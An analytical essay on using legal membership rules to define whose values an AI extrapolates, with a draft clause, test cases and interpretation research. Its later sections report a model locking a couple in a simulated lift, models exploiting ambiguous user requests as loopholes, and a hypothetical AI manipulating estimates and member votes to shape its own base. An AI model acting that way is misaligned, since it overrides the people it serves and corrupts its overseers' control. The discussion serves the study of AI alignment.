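A reference date from before anyone could copy a mind would stop most of this. However many copies Dr. Evil made, none would have been alive on that date. It would also remove any reason to have children for their votes. The date must already have passed when people first hear of it, because otherwise they could make copies before it arrives.

The date alone doesn't determine how to treat a member who has since been copied. Every copy remembers being alive on that date and could claim to be the original, so a rule would have to give each original person one share and make the copies divide it.

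Even with a cutoff date, killing people could exclude them if members must also be alive when the machine starts. Including the dead would help only if the AI could work out their wishes without a brain to read, and a government that destroyed its victims' records along with their bodies could make that very difficult. The date also doesn't protect against propaganda or forced assimilation unless someone recorded what people valued at the time.

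The choice of date affects who has standing. A commenter asks why, if a year-2000 population seems fairer than today's, we should accept the gains that some groups made between 1900 and 2000. Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900 and has less than a tenth now, so the 1900 date would give Europeans a much larger share. An early enough date would also leave almost nobody alive to consult, and even a date in 2000 would exclude everyone now under 25, roughly two-fifths of humanity.

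One commenter suggests treating the future like an estate, in which children born later receive part of their parents' share. Copies could likewise divide the original's share, so making more of them would add no weight, and young people would not be left out entirely. But an only child would eventually have as much weight as six siblings together. The commenter adds that an heir who kills another heir usually loses his share. A court can apply this rule to an individual, but it is less clear how an AI would apply it to a country whose army had killed the other heirs, when most of the country's people had no part in the decision.

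## A membership clause for an AI built from legal rules

Very little has been published on how well legal membership rules would define an AI's extrapolation base. The scores in this table and the draft clause after it are new and untested.

| Rule | Does it give an answer for everyone? | Can someone apply it from observable facts? | Does it resist manipulation? | Does it survive changes in science? | Can someone correct its mistakes? |
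|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Mixed: "human" is clear for billions of people but not for embryos | Mixed: human form is visible, sentience isn't | Weak: software copies could have the property | Weak: a new theory of consciousness would change the answer | Weak: a bad definition excludes a whole class at once |
| Event | Strong: nearly everyone has clearly been born or hasn't | Strong: births have dates and witnesses | Strong: nobody can change a past birth | Strong: no discovery undoes a birth | Weak: anyone the event misses stays out |
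| Lineage | Weak: the founders must come from another rule | Mixed: DNA proves parentage, but old records are patchy | Mixed: families can have more children | Mixed: donors and surrogates complicate parenthood | Weak: descendants inherit a founder's exclusion |
| List | Strong: a name is on it or it isn't | Strong: a clerk can look it up | Weak: the keeper can add or remove names | Strong: the names don't depend on a theory | Mixed: adding a name is easy if the keeper agrees |
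| Admission | Weak: there is no answer until someone decides | Mixed: days of residence are easy to count, character isn't | Weak: insiders can sell places or admit allies | Strong: members can take account of discoveries | Mixed: it can admit people whom other rules missed, if members want them |

Event rules do best, provided the date has already passed. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, though, because the tests don't matter equally. A list of humanity does well on three tests, but whoever keeps it could quietly remove people.

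A design in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is the closest thing to a published clause. It counts every human who exists when the designers create the AI, and averages the values that a model of each person assigns to possible futures. For young children, it uses models of their parents or guardians. This is an event rule with a reference date and a proxy rule, but people could anticipate the date and make copies or kill rivals before it. The proxy rule would also give extra weight to parents of large families.

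Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, takes up the related question of whose goals an AI should serve and answers it from the law of agency and contract. An assistant that suggests a holiday spot is like a stranger offering an opinion. If it then negotiates a hotel price for you and takes your payment, it should act as your agent and put your interests ahead of its developer's. These rules are for choosing among people whose existence nobody doubts. They also require the agent and the person it serves to agree to the relationship, and humanity as a whole has no way to do that.

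### A draft clause

The draft uses an event to determine the first members and an admission rule to determine later ones. The date it uses is arbitrary and has already passed.

1. **First members.** Every human being who had been born alive by noon UTC on 1 January 2026 (the reference moment), and had not died by then, is a member.
2. **Meanings.** A human being is a living organism of the human species, whatever its abilities, appearance or legal status. Birth is complete when the whole body is outside the mother. Death is the irreversible loss of all brain function, by the medical standards of the reference moment.
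3. **Missing evidence.** If the evidence shows that someone existed but leaves it unclear whether they meet the conditions in part 1, they are a member.
4. **People nobody can consult.** Members count whether or not any record names them. If the AI can't learn their number or their wishes without harming them, it uses the best estimate that distant observation allows.
5. **Shares.** Each member has one equal share. Copies of a member divide that member's share.
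6. **Admission.** The members may admit others if two-thirds of the shares, after extrapolation, agree. Nobody may remove a member, except to delete an invented or duplicate entry.

Part 3 works like the presumption for foundlings, and part 4 uses imputation, as the census does. Part 6 differs from Yudkowsky, who would let a large enough majority disenfranchise everyone else. The Cherokee vote against the Freedmen is a reason to forbid that. The two-thirds threshold is a guess.

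### Eight candidates

| Candidate | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A girl born at 1 p.m. UTC on the reference date | Not a member | Part 1: she was born an hour late |
| A full-term foetus at noon | Not a member | Part 2: birth was not complete |
| A patient on a ventilator whose brain has died | Not a member | Part 2: the definition of death |
| A cryonics patient frozen in 2010 | Not a member | Part 2: the medical standards of 2026 |
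| An islander whom no outsider has met | Member | Part 1, with part 4 supplying the wishes |
| Conjoined twins with two brains | Unclear | Nothing: part 2 doesn't say how to count organisms |
| A digital copy of a member | Part of the member's share | Part 5 |
| A member's genetically altered great-granddaughter, born in 2090 | Not a member unless admitted | Part 1, then part 6 |

The girl and the foetus could be the same child. She is still in the womb at noon, so the clause excludes her, even though she is a healthy newborn by one o'clock. A boy born in the next room at 11:55 is a member, although both children will live with the AI's decisions for about as long.

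The clause could fix this with a rule from inheritance law, admitting a child already in the womb at the reference moment if she is later born alive. But nobody observes the moment of conception, so someone would have to estimate it in cases near the new boundary. Admitting every child born within nine months after the reference moment would be simpler, though it would include a few premature babies conceived after that moment and exclude a few overdue ones conceived before it. Any child conceived much later would still depend on part 6.

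Under the clause's definition of death, the ventilated patient is dead in New Jersey as well as in California. His family may believe that he is alive, and they could fairly say that the clause favors one side of a religious dispute. Excluding him makes little practical difference, because his brain no longer holds any wishes for the AI to read.

Because the clause fixes the medical standards at 2026, applying it also doesn't require predicting whether anyone will ever revive the cryonics patient. But if someone does revive him in 2090, he will be a living man with memories of the twentieth century who is excluded from the base. A designer could add that such a patient becomes a member on the day he wakes up. His membership would then depend on a dated event rather than a forecast, but he would have no say in anything the AI had done before then.

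The islander is a member even if no one has counted her, but the AI would know very little about what she wants. If she is Sentinelese, the AI would do better to respect the one wish her people have made obvious, to be left alone, and to leave her other wishes blank rather than fill them in from other islanders'.

Part 3 doesn't help with the conjoined twins, because no evidence is missing. Everyone can see how their bodies are joined, and the difficulty is whether to call them one organism or two. The presumption for foundlings doesn't help Lena for the same reason. Extending part 3 to cover doubts about meaning would admit most of the disputed candidates at once, since many people think a foetus is a human being in every sense, and others would say the same of a digital mind. A narrower fix would be to count one member for each living brain, which settles nearly all cases of conjoined twins,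 though not those whose brains are joined.

The rule on copies prevents Dr. Evil from multiplying his own influence, but it lets him steal other people's. Suppose he obtains a scan of Maria's brain, makes 999 copies and edits them all to want what he wants. Part 5 divides Maria's share by a thousand, so she keeps one part and he effectively controls the rest. If he did this to half of humanity, he would control almost half of the base without adding a member. The original person should therefore keep the whole share unless she chooses to divide it. This change doesn't settle what happens when the original has died and only copies remain, so a thief has a reason to kill her.

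Because the great-granddaughter was born after the reference date, she cannot be a first member, and neither the designer nor the AI has to settle the difficult question of whether she is still human despite her altered genes. The members decide whether to admit her, though Seth Baum's point about posthumans suggests they might refuse.

### Courts, appeals and amendment

A badly worded law can survive for a long time because people keep repairing it. Congress and the states overturned *Dred Scott* by constitutional amendment, and California's legislature rewrote its law of murder within months of *Keeler*. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) count this as one of law's main attractions in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. When a legislature changes the law, the target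 changes for an AI that follows it, so nobody has to foresee everything.

A membership clause loses this advantage if nobody can edit it after the AI starts. If somebody can, that person has more power than any member, because changing the membership changes what the AI does. Part 6 is a partial substitute for amendment, since it allows only changes the existing members want.

The birth rule and the reference date depend least on courts, because people seldom need a judge to tell them whether someone has been born. Default rules depend on them more. When a statute has a gap, a judge has to fill it to settle the case, but the clause has to contain its own answer for the twins. A designer would therefore need to write more defaults than a legislature does, and write them earlier.

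Some of the work of an appeal court could happen before anyone switches the machine on. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges and revises its answers by a written list of principles. They point out that the method has nothing like appellate review, and they propose a way of finding ambiguous rules. Several interpreters apply a rule to the same case, and the researchers measure how much the answers differ. If *p*(*y*) is the fraction who give answer *y*, their disagreement is

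*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

For a yes-or-no question, *D* is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. Suppose twelve interpreters read the draft clause. They would presumably all admit an ordinary adult, so *D* would be 0. If eleven excluded the cryonics patient and one admitted him, *D* would be 0.41. If they split six to six over whether the twins are one member or two, *D* would be 1, and the drafter would know to rewrite that part.

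He and colleagues tested this on rules that a model's conversations should follow. They had one model apply each rule under twelve methods of interpretation adapted from legal practice, and another rewrite the rules that caused the most disagreement. Rewriting one rule, "minimize overall threats to humanity", reduced the average disagreement from 0.41 to 0.03. Under the new wording, the model was to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

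Their theory is about reducing disagreement in the worst case, while their experiments reduced average disagreement over a set of difficult cases. The worst case is the better target for a membership clause, because in an average, about eight billion easy cases would hide a terrible answer for a few strange ones. Agreement also doesn't make an answer right. A clause that admitted nobody would produce no disagreement, and He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee a result that matches the rule-maker's intent.

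### One definition for everything

Each legal definition of a person applies only for a limited purpose, so an error in one statute does limited damage, and the people it harms may have rights under another.

An extrapolation base has no such divisions if the AI acts on its members' wishes in everything. Being left out would then affect a person's health, property and safety at once, so copying a definition from a statute with a narrower purpose is risky. The strict birth cutoff is harmless in a census because a girl born an hour after it will appear in the next count, but an AI's extrapolation base may be set only once.

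The legal practice of granting some rights without others would still be useful. A designer could use the clause only to decide whose wishes the AI consults, and write separate protections for beings it excludes. The Whanganui River has guardians but no vote, and a designer could give animals, embryos or frozen patients something similar. Likewise, in Boeglin's account of agency law, an agent puts one person's interests first but doesn't have to commit crimes against others on that person's behalf. Such protections would make a mistake in the clause less harmful, though designers would still have to get the AI to respect them when the people it consults would prefer otherwise.

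Legal differences between countries cause another problem. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment* (2026), Boeglin says that aligning an AI to local law lets its behaviour reflect the values of different societies, but that a developer might reasonably refuse to follow the law of some jurisdictions. Following local law works for an assistant that books hotels, because it can follow Indiana's law in Indiana. A single extrapolation base needs one definition of death for everybody, so a developer who can choose which country's definition to borrow can also choose who is included in the base.

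### The ordinary meaning of "human"

Like most statutes, the draft relies on people's general agreement about who is human. An AI might not share that agreement, and some evidence on how language models read legal terms is a reason for caution.

Language models appeal as a guide to the meaning of legal wording because they are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary language. Federal judge Kevin Newsom, for instance, has used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers with those of people who had considered similar questions about legal wording. It found a moderate match at best and concluded that this was too weak for use in court.

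*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects to the practice even when the answer sounds sensible. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a court must decide whether an ambulance is one. If a model simply answers yes, it picks one of several reasonable readings but appears to report a fact about English. The other readings are left out, along with the public argument that people expect before a court rules against them. Justice Sutherland did something similar when he relied on the common man's understanding of the word "white".

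None of this suggests that a model would fail to recognise an ordinary adult as human. Researchers choose contested words because they would learn little from easy ones. An event rule for human beings can therefore still rely on common understanding for nearly everyone. Common understanding doesn't settle the remaining cases, so the drafter should decide those by name, as California's murder statute does with the foetus.

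### Reading the clause by its purpose

The clause could be much shorter if an AI could read it by its purpose, as a judge might read "fertilization" to include a cloned embryo. Researchers on legal alignment think this might eventually work. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* treats getting judges to decide cases properly and getting AI models to follow human values as fundamentally similar problems. In both, people write words now to control decisions they can't foresee. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI instructed to "respect privacy" whose user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous accounts. The AI could compare similar past cases and work out what the instruction was meant to protect. They say current systems can't reason well enough about moral principles to do this effectively, but they expect improvement.

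He and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4, an older model, controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It followed the rule's purpose but ignored nearly everything people value about being able to leave a lift.

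In another experiment, they asked five openly available models whether real chatbot answers complied with 56 principles from an early constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a principle about wanting only "humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of cases. Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced the disagreement, but only a few methods helped with the principle about humanity. Today's leading models are much more capable than these five, so the figures may be out of date. The principles also concerned how a chatbot should behave, not who belongs to humanity.

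Even an AI that reasoned well could not ask humanity what the clause was for, since it needs the clause to identify humanity. Legislatures leave records of debates and reports that help later readers understand a law's purpose. According to He and colleagues, AI constitutions generally lack such records. A designer could publish a statement of the clause's purpose with the clause, so that people could debate that purpose before the AI starts and the programmers couldn't privately change their account of it afterwards.

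If the stated purpose is to give every human mind alive at the reference moment an equal say, that resolves the ordinary case of conjoined twins, since they have two minds. It also favours Maria over the thief who copied her. If the purpose is to give a say to everyone who has to live with the AI, it covers the girl born at 1 p.m., but also everyone born in the next thousand years. An AI that followed this second purpose in every case would abandon the reference date.

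Contract law suggests a limit on the use of purpose. Boeglin explains that a party to a contract gives words their ordinary meaning in context and gives great weight to the agreement's main purpose, but generally may not override express terms on the grounds that it knows what is best for the other side. An AI could similarly use the statement of purpose where the wording leaves a case open, as with the twins, but not to change a date. This would exclude the girl unless the drafter had added the inheritance rule. That is a drawback, but a drafter can find and fix such a case in advance more easily than she can predict everything an AI might infer from a purpose.

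### An interpreter with something to gain

Law has always had to deal with people who look for loopholes. Mrs Chen used one in Irish nationality law, and voters later closed it. A superintelligence could search for loopholes far more widely than her lawyers did, and might act on one before anyone noticed.

Current models already do this on a small scale. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models instructions that conflicted with what a user wanted, followed by an ambiguous request from the user. Some models recognised the ambiguity and chose the reading that suited their instructions. To do this, a model has to understand what the user meant, so better interpretation alone would not prevent it.

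Kolt and colleagues call an undiscovered flaw in a legal framework a "legal zero-day", by analogy with software flaws that hackers find before the manufacturer does. They suggest borrowing rules that restrain lawyers and judges, such as bans on frivolous claims and absurd readings of statutes. They also discuss designing AI systems that accept the law as a standard for their conduct rather than merely trying to avoid penalties. If designers could reliably do that, the clause would need much less protection. But getting an AI to sincerely accept a standard is most of the alignment problem, so a membership clause shouldn't depend on it.

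An AI that preferred an easily satisfied population could exploit some parts of the draft much more than others. It could do little with part 1, since it can't change who was alive at noon on a past date. Part 4 would give it far more freedom, because it could choose whichever estimate of the islanders' wishes was most convenient, and do the same for anyone else it claimed it couldn't consult safely. Part 3 would let it claim to have found evidence of missing people who happened to agree with it. In part 6, the AI itself works out how the members would vote on newcomers, so it effectively decides the result of a vote that affects its own future.

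As a precaution, designers could settle the methods of estimation before anyone knows what the AI would do with each result, as the Census Bureau did with imputation. They could also have a separate system establish membership without access to the consequences. That would not protect part 6, because extrapolating the members' votes requires doing much of what the main AI does.

Another precaution is to look for ways to exploit the clause before using it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search existing laws for loopholes and help to close them. A designer could reward a system for finding readings of the draft that double one person's influence, which might well have exposed the theft of Maria's share. But a more capable AI could find loopholes that the earlier system missed.

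Kolt and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that legal methods could work for superintelligence. They note that law already governs complicated organisations such as multinational companies, that AI should get better at legal reasoning as it improves, and that advanced systems might help enforce the rules, though they describe these as hopeful predictions. The comparison with companies is probably the weakest of the three, because a superintelligence might not depend on people as a company does. A company acts through people whom a court can fine or imprison, and it needs banks, customers and staff, who can refuse to cooperate.
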